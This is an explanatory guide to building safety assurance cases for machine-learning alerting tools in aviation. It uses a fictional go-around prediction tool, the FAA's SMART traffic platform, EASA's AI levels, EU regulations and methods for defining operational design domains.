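# Assurance cases for machine-learning alerts in air transport operations

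## What the alerting tools do and what an assurance case is

Airlines, airports and air traffic services use machine-learning tools that predict operational problems and alert staff who can act on them. A tool may predict that a crew is about to break off a landing, or that a block of airspace will soon hold more aircraft than its controllers can handle. Engineers write the rules that conventional software follows, but a machine-learning tool bases its predictions on patterns in past data, so nobody can establish that it is safe by reading through its rules. Its safety is instead established with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

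### From data feed to mitigation

The worked example from here on is a fictional tool in the control tower of a fictional airport with 100,000 arrivals and 300 go-arounds a year. In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing attempt and climbs away for another approach. Crews train for go-arounds, and most pass without incident. But if the tower controller has just cleared a departure from the same runway, the two aircraft may climb out close together, and the controller must separate them at short notice. The tool alerts the controller when it predicts a go-around, so that the controller can keep the next departure on the ground.

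The path begins with data feeds, which here would carry the radar position of the arriving aircraft every few seconds, the wind, and the position of the aircraft ahead. Software turns these data into the model's inputs, such as height above the normal descent path. A fault at this stage affects every later stage. If the radar feed freezes and the alerts stop, a controller may think the model is predicting a normal landing, so the display has to distinguish "no data" from "no alert".

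The model uses these inputs to compute a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers build the model by fitting it to past approaches, each labelled with whether a go-around followed. A high score means that the current approach resembles those that ended in a go-around. Developers have to check whether the score can be read as a probability. A score of 0.2 means a 20 per cent chance of a go-around only if about one in five approaches with that score ended in one.

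The threshold is the score above which the model's output becomes an alert, a message telling staff that the tool predicts or detects a condition that may need action. People choose the threshold, and two measures describe what they get for their choice. Precision is the share of alerts that the predicted event follows. Recall is the share of events that an alert preceded. Suppose that one setting of the invented tool gives these results over a year, with at most one alert per arrival:

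| | Go-around | Normal landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| No alert | 100 | 99,400 | 99,500 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Precision is 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent, and recall is 200 out of 300, or 67 per cent. The tool raises a false alert on only 0.3 per cent of normal landings, yet false alerts outnumber correct ones, because normal landings are so much more common than go-arounds. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. This tool is right about 99.6 per cent of arrivals; a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 99.7 per cent. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 100 missed go-arounds, usually at the price of lower precision. (The figures illustrate the definitions and are not targets.)

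An alert also has to come early enough. Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it predicts. If an alert appears when an aircraft is four nautical miles from the runway and the crew breaks off the landing at one mile, the lead time at 140 knots is about 77 seconds. In that time, the controller has to notice the alert, decide what to do, and speak to the departing crew. An earlier alert would give the controller more time, but the model would have less data from the approach and would probably make more mistakes.

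A person then decides whether to act on the alert. The mitigation is the operational action taken in response, in this case holding a departure or changing the spacing between aircraft. Authorisation is a decision by a named, competent person that must come before anyone carries out the mitigation. In the example, the tower controller both receives the alert and authorises the mitigation, but elsewhere those may be different people in different buildings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into levels partly by how much of this decision stays with a person. Some alerts leave the person nothing to decide. A correct go-around prediction with no departure waiting is a nuisance alert, meaning one that is correct by the tool's rules but of no use to the person receiving it. It does not count as an error when precision is calculated, although the controller still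 has to look at it.

### How far ahead the tools look

Aviation alerts vary widely in how much warning they give, and shorter warnings leave less room for human judgement. Safety nets, the last automatic warnings before a possible collision, give the least time. TCAS, the collision avoidance system aboard airliners, instructs the crew to climb or descend roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. On the ground, short-term conflict alert projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller up to about two minutes ahead. Most safety nets in service use fixed rules and geometry, without machine learning. They are included here for comparison, because a crew with only seconds left follows the instruction before questioning it.

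The European research project SafeOPS studied go-around prediction for tower controllers. The prediction comes about a minute ahead, which gives the controller enough time to make a decision but hardly enough to get a second opinion. The controller cannot work out why the score is high, and will mostly either act on the alert or disregard it.

Traffic management tools work hours or more ahead. They predict where demand will exceed the capacity of an airport or a piece of airspace, and the response is to delay departures or reroute flights. Several people can review a prediction before it affects a flight, and a wrong one typically causes delays and extra fuel use. A wrong prediction can still affect safety indirectly, for instance if it overestimates capacity and the same controllers receive too many flights.

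### The FAA's SMART platform

The large current example is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA both regulates US aviation and runs US air traffic control. It began using SMART on 21 September 2026 around Washington's three airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The agency had awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract in June, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

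SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. The FAA's prelaunch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems. The platform predicts traffic flows, looks for conflicts between flight plans and available capacity before flights depart, and updates its recommendations on routes and departure times through the day. Shepardson reported that the FAA planned to start with a narrower use, rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather.

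Officials and contractors have given different accounts of the lead time. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, quoted by Travel Tomorrow, spoke of a controller learning of a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes, and changing one aircraft's path slightly. That same month, a director at the aerospace company Thales described the FAA's vision as predicting conditions from six months to a few hours before a flight, according to Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026). By the launch, the tool was being described as a way to change schedules and routes hours or days in advance, according to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). These uses need separate assessment because a forecast two hours ahead and one six months ahead go wrong in different ways, and a test of one provides little evidence about the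 other.

According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward scheduling recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual air traffic facilities. In Ryan's account, local management there decides whether to implement them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. By contrast, an Ars Technica passage reposted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) said that local controllers decide whether to accept a recommendation. The New York Times, quoted by Klawans (2026) in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, also wrote that controllers could heed or ignore the advice. An assurance case would have to specify which of them decides, because a facility manager and a working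 controller have different information and different amounts of time.

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. It credited the system with helping to reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying in total. These figures measure efficiency. They leave out how many recommendations SMART made, how many the staff rejected and how many were wrong, so readers can't calculate precision or recall from them. Even with those counts, SMART would be harder to assess than the go-around tool, because rerouting flights around predicted congestion may prevent the congestion, and a correct prediction then looks the same as a false one. Holding a departure does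 not prevent the predicted go-around, so the tower can check afterwards whether the alert was right.

Critics in Congress have focused on the missing evidence. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers heard of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also raised concerns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked, at a time when the US is short of controllers. The midair collision near Reagan National that killed 67 people in January 2025 influenced the letter's wording.

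Duffy replied that the tool was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace, Shepardson reported. His reply addresses the fear that software will direct aircraft, which SMART does not do, but not the questions about testing and training. A person with full authority to refuse a recommendation protects the operation only if that person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, and a plausible error in a capacity forecast could get past the specialists, the Command Center and the local manager in turn. The lawmakers wrote of life-or-death decisions, which fits the separation of aircraft much better than it fits scheduling. At the launch, Rose (2026) reported a different complaint in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, that SMART will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. This complaint is about priorities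 and has no bearing on whether the tool is safe.

The timing of the rollout has intensified the dispute. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use. Counted from 21 September, it would have run to 20 December, but the FAA announced the nationwide extension on day 50. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, and reports that on 24 November House Democrats were again asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight. This does not show that the FAA skipped a safety assessment, since it may have one that it has not released. The lawmakers have asked for a copy of the signed Safety Risk Management Document, if there is one.

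### The parts of an assurance case

Much of what the lawmakers asked for belongs in an assurance case, including how the FAA validated the models, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, who may override a recommendation, and which measures will be used to judge whether the evaluation has succeeded. Even extensive answers to these questions may not settle whether the tool is safe enough to use. An assurance case connects them to a conclusion about that, and it has five kinds of part.

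A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "false alerts do not create a hazard on the runway". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, written procedures and service records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. People leave out this part most often because they think good test results are enough. Context is the set of conditions under which the claim holds, including the place, the users and the version of the tool. An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proof. Writing assumptions down lets people check them later.

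For the invented go-around tool, one small piece of the case might read:

- **Claim:** At this airport, a false go-around alert does not create a hazard on the runway.
- **Argument:** The only mitigation that the procedure permits is to keep a waiting departure at its holding point, where it is clear of the runway.
- **Evidence:** The tower's written procedure, and recordings of simulator sessions in which controllers received false alerts and did nothing beyond holding the departure.

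The words "at this airport" state the context, since another airport might have a different runway layout or procedure. The assumption is that controllers in the real tower will behave as they did in the simulator. If a controller instead reacted to a false alert by telling a departing aircraft to stop when it was already rolling fast, the alert would have created a hazard, because stopping at high speed carries its own risks. The simulator recordings would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the claim.

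This fragment also leaves out the 100 go-arounds a year that get no alert. The natural argument is that controllers handle these as they do today, without a tool. This argument holds only if controllers keep watching for go-arounds themselves after months of being alerted to most of them, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will. A full case links many such claims under one main claim about the whole operation.

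The organisation that puts the tool into operational use is generally responsible for producing the case, because it controls the procedures, training and staffing on which the argument depends. For the go-around tool, that is the air navigation service provider, which employs the tower controllers. An airline would produce the case for a tool that alerts its dispatchers, and an airport operator for one that alerts its apron or runway staff. The FAA is responsible for the SMART case because it operates the service, so the lawmakers asked whether its operating arm, the Air Traffic Organization, had carried out an evaluation under its own safety management system.

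The supplier has a smaller role, but nobody else can fill it, because the supplier knows what data went into the model, how the model performed in tests and where it performed badly. The service provider needs all of this as evidence. A supplier can properly claim that its model reaches a certain recall on a certain set of approaches, but not that the tower is safe with the tool in it, because the supplier does not decide what a controller does when the alert appears. Contracts therefore need to secure the supplier's evidence before purchase, including access to test results and notice of any change to the model. A service provider that asks for these after buying the tool may be unable to complete the assurance case.

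## Deciding which rules apply and how much assurance is needed

A service provider must know how much evidence its own assurance case needs before it can ask a supplier for the right evidence. A tool that counts last month's go-arounds needs far less evidence than one that stops an aircraft from entering the runway, even if both run on the same model. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that the effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

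### Classifying the tool

Classification begins with identifying the decision that the tool's output influences. For the go-around tool, this is the tower controller's decision to release the next departure. The classification has to reflect how staff will really use the tool, and EASA suggests that authorities also ask what it should not be used for. If a supervisor at the invented airport later used the scores to tighten the spacing between arrivals, the tool would influence a second decision with its own hazards, which the first classification would not cover.

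The provider then establishes whether anyone checks the output before relying on it. A useful check draws on information that the tool did not supply, and the person making it needs enough time and skill to reject a wrong output. A specialist who receives a congestion forecast the day before can compare it with the airlines' schedules, while a controller with 77 seconds has far fewer options.

Finally, the provider has to judge severity separately for false and missing alerts. A false go-around alert delays a waiting departure by a minute or two, provided the controller only holds it. A missing alert can be far more serious, because a controller who has come to expect alerts may not notice the go-around until a departure is already climbing out ahead of it.

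### Where the tool falls on EASA's scale

EASA's four levels describe how the person and the system share the work. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user or any link to decision-making. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyse it or make a decision. A Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, advanced automation, people have little or no real-time role.

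Levels 1 to 3 each have two sublevels. A Level 1A system supplies or analyses information, and a Level 1B system also helps the person choose what to do. At 2A (cooperation), the system carries out tasks the person assigns, and the person keeps full authority. At 2B (collaboration), the two work towards a shared goal and can shift tasks between them as the situation changes, so the person has only partial authority. A 3A system acts on its own, but a person can step in when it raises an alert, while a 3B system acts without any human supervision.

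The go-around tool could exist in four versions:

| Version | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Background statistics | Counts past go-arounds by runway and wind, for a report that nobody uses to make decisions | 0 |
| Alert | Tells the controller that a go-around is likely | 1A |
| Alert with recommended action | Also advises the controller to hold the next departure | 1B |
| Automatic action | Switches on the red stop lights at the holding point, which the controller can switch off | 2A |

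The level depends on use as much as on design. Once the tower manager uses the statistics to decide how far apart arrivals should be, the statistics are linked to decision-making and belong at Level 1A. The automatic version stays at Level 2A only if the controller can oversee it in practice. If the lights change too quickly for anyone to intervene, the tool is closer to Level 3, regardless of what is written in its manual. The FAA's SMART platform would be Level 1B because it recommends routes and departure times.

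Moving up a level can make a tool more useful. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), from an EU-funded research project, reviews a similar tool for the cockpit. The tool predicts that an approach will become unstable, meaning that speed, height or descent rate will stray outside set limits, and sends the crew a text message. The reviewers thought the tool's value was limited because it didn't recommend an action, and pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach anyway. Adding a recommendation would address the first criticism and move the tool from 1A to 1B. The developers would then have to show that both the prediction and the recommended action are right.

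A provider has to consider both a tool's level and the severity of an error when deciding how much assurance the tool needs. Software that automatically reassigns parking stands may pose almost no danger even with little supervision, whereas a 1A display that wrongly shows a runway as clear could contribute to a collision. In the invented tower, the step from 1B to 2A matters because a false prediction can then affect the runway without a controller's decision. If the lights turned red just as an aircraft was crossing the holding point, the crew might stop with part of the aircraft beyond it.

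### Whether a controller's glance counts as verification

Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that people can use its output without checking it. The idea comes from software development, where a code generator needs no separate evidence if engineers test everything it produces, because the tests should expose its errors. EASA's September 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to AI-based tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk.

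The background statistics could pass this test because an analyst can recount the month's 25 or so go-arounds from the tower log, which does not depend on the tool, before anyone uses the report.

The alert fails this test because the controller has nothing to compare the prediction with before the go-around happens. A controller who checks the radar display or looks out of the window will often see an aircraft four miles away flying a normal approach. The tower would have little use for the tool if controllers could tell at a glance which approaches would end in a go-around. The check is also not fully independent, because the controller's display and the tool both use radar data, and one faulty feed could cause errors in both.

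The controller's glance also covers only the 500 alerts a year, or 0.5 per cent of the tool's outputs. Even a controller who judged every alert correctly would find none of the 100 missed go-arounds, because the tool shows nothing for those arrivals.

Relying on controllers to watch every arrival again assumes that they stay vigilant after months of alerts. Staff could compare every arrival with the tower log afterwards. This full, independent check would come too late for the aircraft concerned, but it would give the provider good evidence about the model.

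A controller who authorises holding the departure is responsible for that mitigation, but the authorisation does not establish that the prediction was right. EASA's paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for giving that person a clear and workable role, training and the means to override the system.

EASA also probably did not intend the exemption to cover live alerts. Its paper distinguishes AI-based systems, which support operations or human decisions, from AI-based tools, which find patterns in large data sets or help to identify emerging risks. The go-around alert fits the first description better. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides presented by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows AI-based tools as a strand of work separate from the main rulemaking. A provider that claimed the exemption would have to justify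 calling the alert a "tool" as well as relying on the glance.

Without the exemption, the provider can still argue that modest assurance is enough. Its best argument is that a false alert does little harm under the tower's procedure, even if nobody verifies it. The provider can then put most of its effort into examining failures to alert and what controllers do when no alert appears.

### The law already in force

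Even before AI-specific rules apply, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires an air traffic service provider in the EU to assess planned changes to its functional system, meaning the equipment, procedures and people that together deliver the service. The go-around alert is such a change because it adds a display, a procedure for holding departures and new training for controllers. The duty applies even though the tool only gives advice, and it would apply equally to a tool without machine learning.

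The provider first notifies its competent authority, usually the national regulator, of the planned change. It then carries out a safety assessment covering the parts it is changing and the parts that interact with them. The assessment identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses and evaluates the risks, and specifies how the provider will monitor the change in service. The provider must support its conclusion with a complete, documented and valid argument, in effect a safety case, that the change will meet the criteria and continue to meet them. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for approval before putting it into service.

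Providers of other services, such as radar data, must complete a narrower safety support assessment, which shows that the service behaves as specified under stated conditions. The SafeTeam review interprets the regulation similarly for advisory tools, with the service provider validating and approving the tool under its own safety management system. The equipment may also need a certificate or declaration under the EU's rules for air traffic ground equipment, and the provider should settle this with the authority before signing a contract. For tools used by airlines and airports, the starting points are the regulations on air operations (No 965/2012) and aerodromes (No 139/2014).

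Regulation 2017/373 gives no method for machine learning. The provider must decide how much test data is enough or what recall a go-around tool needs, and the authority can accept or dispute that decision. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will eventually help to fill this gap, but it affects air traffic services mostly indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, to require the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. RGPD's *Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* gives the wording as "shall be taken into account". The requirements cover areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 binds the Commission as a rule-maker and creates no separate duty for a control tower.

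The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. But it makes Article 108 apply from 27 July, six days before the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. According to the same text, systems under a listed group of sector laws, including aviation law, are for most purposes not directly subject to the AI Act. Neither of the later dates is therefore a deadline for the go-around tool, and the postponement does not suspend the provider's duties under Regulation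 2017/373.

The Omnibus also extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the law's description of this as a "technical correction", but the effect on alerting tools is larger than that phrase suggests. The original Article 108 already covered air traffic management, and the added articles cover flight operations and aerodromes, which would include an airline's dispatch tool or an airport's apron tool.

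All of this concerns safety components, a term the Omnibus narrowed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The go-around alert qualifies because its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. Systems intended solely for user assistance, service efficiency or optimisation are excluded, and this would probably apply to a tool that only reroutes flights to save fuel.

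The definition depends on the intended purpose that the AI Act's "provider" declares, and that provider is usually the supplier. Suppliers therefore have some incentive to describe a safety tool as controller assistance. The description does not change the tower's duty under Regulation 2017/373. If the safety case relies on the alert to reduce a risk but the supplier claims the alert has no safety function, the service provider should resolve the contradiction before purchase.

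### Drafts and guidance

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications meant to turn the AI Act's general requirements into aviation terms. EASA says it aims to support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies and to create a framework that could later extend to others. The draft includes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, suggested ways to comply, and explanatory guidance. The comment period ran until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list.

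*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the proposal was still awaiting responses to those comments. It described the proposal as covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. All versions of the go-around tool that support or replace a controller's action would fall within that scope, as long as the automatic version stays under real oversight.

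A second proposal is due to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, and in September Ryan still described it as a future step. This second text matters more to a service provider than the first, because EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list Regulation 2017/373 among the laws it intends to amend, along with those on air operations, aerodromes and controller licensing. EASA can propose such amendments, but the Commission has to adopt them. Until then, any supplier's claim of compliance with NPA 2025-07 refers to a draft.

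The most detailed material available is EASA's concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 in 283 pages and includes a chapter on adjusting its objectives to the risk of the application. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance, but offers it as an aid to preparing approvals until formal rules exist. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements set for one product where the ordinary rules do not cover a new feature. For a tower tool, a provider and its authority could similarly agree at the outset which of the paper's objectives the safety case will meet.

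EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. According to EASA, Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human end user is remote or absent. The proposal therefore matters most to a provider that wants the go-around tool to act without a supervising controller. For the alert alone, a provider can begin with Issue 02 and record which issue it used.

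A joint group of SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies that write technical standards for aviation, is also developing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard process for building and approving safety-related products that contain AI. EASA described it in Issue 02 as still in progress, and Waller's slides from November 2025 list the group as one the agency works with. A provider should treat ARP6983/ED-324 as a draft unless the supplier can produce a published edition, and should ask which version the supplier followed. An authority would still have to accept a published edition as a means of compliance, because publication would not make it law. The provider would also still have to assess the tower's procedures and staffing, because the standard is for developing a product.

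### The United States and the United Kingdom

The FAA's published position on AI consists mainly of principles. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within existing aviation safety processes, starting with lower-risk uses and drawing on industry standards. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The hypothetical go-around tool would be learned AI as long as the supplier releases each new model as a separate version. The roadmap has no counterpart to EASA's levels, so an American case for the same tool would depend more directly on its hazard analysis.

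The working requirements for a tool such as SMART come from the FAA's safety management system. The FAA's operating arm, the Air Traffic Organization, has to analyse the risks of changes to the airspace system and record the result, which is why the lawmakers asked for a signed Safety Risk Management Document. The steps resemble those in Regulation 2017/373, and the main difference is who reviews the work. A European provider notifies an authority that is at least functionally separate from it, while the Air Traffic Organization answers to an oversight office within the FAA. That office can still review the work rigorously, but outsiders have more reason to want to see the document.

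The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 in its domestic law after leaving the EU, so a British tower would follow much the same procedure as a European one, but the AI Act and EASA's new proposals would not apply. For the SafeTeam project, staff of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reviewed an en route assistant that forecasts traffic complexity. They found that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for forecasting tools used only for advice in the planning phase, and warned that deployment could be delayed unless developers make a clear risk-based argument. They consider certification more of a priority once a tool goes beyond advice and takes a primary role in safety-critical work. The review is a research document and does not bind the CAA. It refers providers to existing CAA requirements and guidance, including CAP 670 on air traffic service safety and CAP 1377 on automation.

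In practice, it is hard to keep an advisory tool from taking on a primary role. The same reviewers warned that repeated use of advisory tools under heavy workload can lead to automation bias. A tool could therefore take on a primary role through habit, even if its software and official description stayed the same. The reviewers also found that responsibility among the developer, the service provider and the controller was unclear, and that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision. If a British tower classified the go-around alert as advisory, its safety case would need to state which tasks controllers must still do themselves, because the alert is advisory only while they do those tasks.

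## Stating the limits within which the tool may be used

The scope statement sets out what the tool does, who may use it, for which decision and under what conditions, and it supplies the context for every claim in the assurance case. It should also list the tasks that controllers must still do themselves, because the tower manager, the supplier and the regulator will all read it.

### What goes into a scope statement

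The statement opens with the intended function in a sentence or two and then names the users. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to list everyone who will interact with the system, along with their roles, responsibilities, assumed training and the tasks they will carry out with it. The list also includes less obvious users, such as a supervisor who glances at the alerts when planning the next hour and may have no training in what they mean.

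The provider then names the decision that the tool may inform and lists prohibited uses. Naming only the permitted decision is rarely enough, because people find new uses for whatever appears on a screen. The provider needs at least a draft of these limits early. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask for the intended function, operational limits, human role and data sources before they discuss detailed approval routes.

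The provider should write the site, runway, traffic and weather limits as checkable values. "Not in poor visibility" leaves each controller to judge what counts as poor, whereas staff can compare "visibility of at least 550 metres" with an instrument reading. The provider should also give a figure for lead time. Moving the alert from four nautical miles to two would cut the controller's time to act from 77 seconds to 26, and evidence that controllers can act within 77 seconds does not show that 26 is enough.

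The statement should set a maximum age for the data in each feed. At 140 knots, a radar position that is eight seconds old shows an approaching aircraft about 0.3 nautical miles too far from the runway. The statement should also name the other systems the tool depends on and who maintains them. For example, if the tool takes the order of arrivals from a separate sequencing program and an update slows that program, the tool may measure the gap to the wrong aircraft, even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

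### Limits for the system and limits for the model

EASA uses two terms for these limits. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which staff may use the whole system, including its display and procedures. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, expressed as inputs and their ranges, under which the machine-learning part (the model and the software directly around it) must perform as specified. EASA wants the ODD to include how often different values occur as well as the lowest and highest, because a model whose training data include only a handful of approaches in strong winds may predict badly in them.

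Some conditions do not belong in both the OD and the ODD. Controller training belongs only in the OD, while the interval between radar updates matters mainly to the model. Fog belongs in both, even if the model has no visibility input, because crews may break off more landings in fog and the training data must include those approaches.

The ranges can differ too. EASA allows an ODD that is narrower than the OD, for example with stricter weather limits, and the system then has to operate without the model in conditions that are inside the OD but outside the ODD. In exceptional cases, a range in the ODD can be wider than in the OD. For example, a developer might train the go-around model on winds of up to 45 knots, although the tower will use the tool only up to 35, so that the training data include examples from both sides of the limit.

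In the car industry, the term "operational design domain" (ODD) describes the operating conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA would call the operational domain (OD). Readers of suppliers' documents should therefore check which meaning of ODD applies.

### Deriving the model's limits from the system's

EASA sets out what the two domains must achieve but does not prescribe a method for writing them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one. They work at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and applied their method to PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It uses neural networks to compress very large tables of precalculated advice. The method has five steps:

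1. The developers describe the operation as its users will experience it, including the present system, the reason for changing it and who will do what. They add scenarios, some of which take the system outside its limits to show what happens there.
2. They write the OD as a table. Each row gives a condition, its range, and whether the OD includes or excludes it. The rows cover fixed surroundings, such as airspace; the environment, such as weather and data links; and moving elements, such as other aircraft. The OD for PYCASX includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather.
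3. They divide the system into functions and mark those that use machine learning. In PYCASX these are the functions that work out the avoidance advice, while position sensing and the cockpit display are conventional.
4. They derive a separate ODD for each machine-learning part. PYCASX has two, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres.
5. They use the ODD, together with the part's requirements and the available types of data, to choose the model's inputs and structure.

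In the fourth step, the developers turn the OD into an ODD in three stages. They first go through the OD row by row and keep the conditions that matter to the model's task, either as physical ranges or because they affect the data. For the vertical model, they drop latitude and longitude but keep flight rules, because these influence how aircraft behave.

The developers then convert the remaining rows into quantities that the model can use. Altitude becomes the height difference between two aircraft, up to 10,000 feet in either direction, because each aircraft may climb or descend at 5,000 feet a minute and the model looks up to 60 seconds ahead. The developers also add influences that the OD left out, such as sensor errors and the pilot's reaction time, and look for more in standards and existing datasets. They record each value's distribution and source in two new columns. Finally, independent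 experts review the table for errors and omissions.

For the go-around tool, an OD row that permits landings in winds of up to 35 knots would become a range for the headwind along the runway, with the wind sensor as its source and a distribution drawn from past approaches. In this method, developers also have to validate what they leave out of the OD, because omitting a condition amounts to assuming that it does not affect the system. If the go-around table has no row for a wet runway, the provider is claiming that a wet runway makes no difference to the predictions.

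Werner and colleagues validated the method by comparing the PYCASX results with a selection of EASA's objectives. Their table lists 11 requirements, of which the results met eight fully and three partly. They report 72.2 per cent as fully met, although eight out of 11 is 72.7 per cent. They also compared their ODD for horizontal manoeuvres with the MLEAP research project's ODD for the same use. They count 16 attributes in their own and six in the earlier one. The earlier ODD does not specify the type of aircraft, so it would allow helicopter data into the training set.

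This validation shows that the method can produce a more complete document. However, it covers only one system, the people who devised the method also judged the results, and they did not test whether a model built from the longer list performs better. The PYCASX tables also contain unrealistic entries, such as a pilot reaction time of zero seconds and no GPS error. They give a distribution only for values that never change, because the others depend on data still to be collected. A developer can still enter zero for convenience, but a reviewer will find it in the table.

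### When every input is in range but the combination is new

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table format cannot express conditions that link several parameters or involve time. The first gap is serious because, under their rules, including a range also includes its combination with every other included value. Anyone who fills in one row for wind and another for spacing is therefore claiming that the system works in every permitted wind at every permitted spacing.

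Suppose that the developers of the go-around tool trained its model on two years of arrivals, which they can sort by wind and by the gap to the aircraft ahead:

| | Gap under 4 nautical miles | Gap of 4 nautical miles or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tailwind above 5 knots | 0 | 3,000 |
| All other winds | 60,000 | 137,000 |

The data include tailwinds of up to 10 knots and gaps down to 3 nautical miles, so an arrival with an 8-knot tailwind and a 3-mile gap passes both range checks. But the data contain no example of the two together, because controllers at this airport leave wider gaps in a tailwind. An aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots covers 3 miles in 83 seconds against a 10-knot headwind and in 72 seconds with a 10-knot tailwind, so the tailwind gives the aircraft ahead 11 seconds less to leave the runway. A go-around is therefore more likely when a tailwind and a short gap occur together,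 and the model's score for that combination is not based on any examples of it.

EASA's definitions of both domains let the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. For example, the scope statement can require a gap of at least four miles whenever the tailwind exceeds five knots. It is difficult to find all the combinations that need such a rule. Six inputs divided into five bands each give 15,625 combinations, and two years of data contain only about 600 go-arounds, so at least 96 per cent of the combinations have none. Developers have to choose which combinations to examine, using what controllers and pilots know about the operation.

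EASA's concept paper describes a tool from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management. The tool uses machine-learning models to calculate how far apart aircraft should be on final approach in different winds. Its developers had too little data to prove the models safe for every combination of inputs, so they wrote "coverage functions" that define where the tool may use the models.

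To build these functions, the developers divide data they did not use for training into groups by surface wind, runway, aircraft type and airline, and by one combination that includes headwind and the following aircraft's wake category. For each group, they count how often the calculated distance would bring aircraft closer together in time than reference values allow. One target is that no more than 1 per cent of pairs fall below the lowest reference value. A group counts as covered only if its error rate and the upper end of the statistical uncertainty both meet the targets, each within a small tolerance. For any other group, the tool switches to a more cautious calculation without machine learning. This method is much stronger than a list of ranges, although a gap can still remain in a combination that nobody chose to examine.

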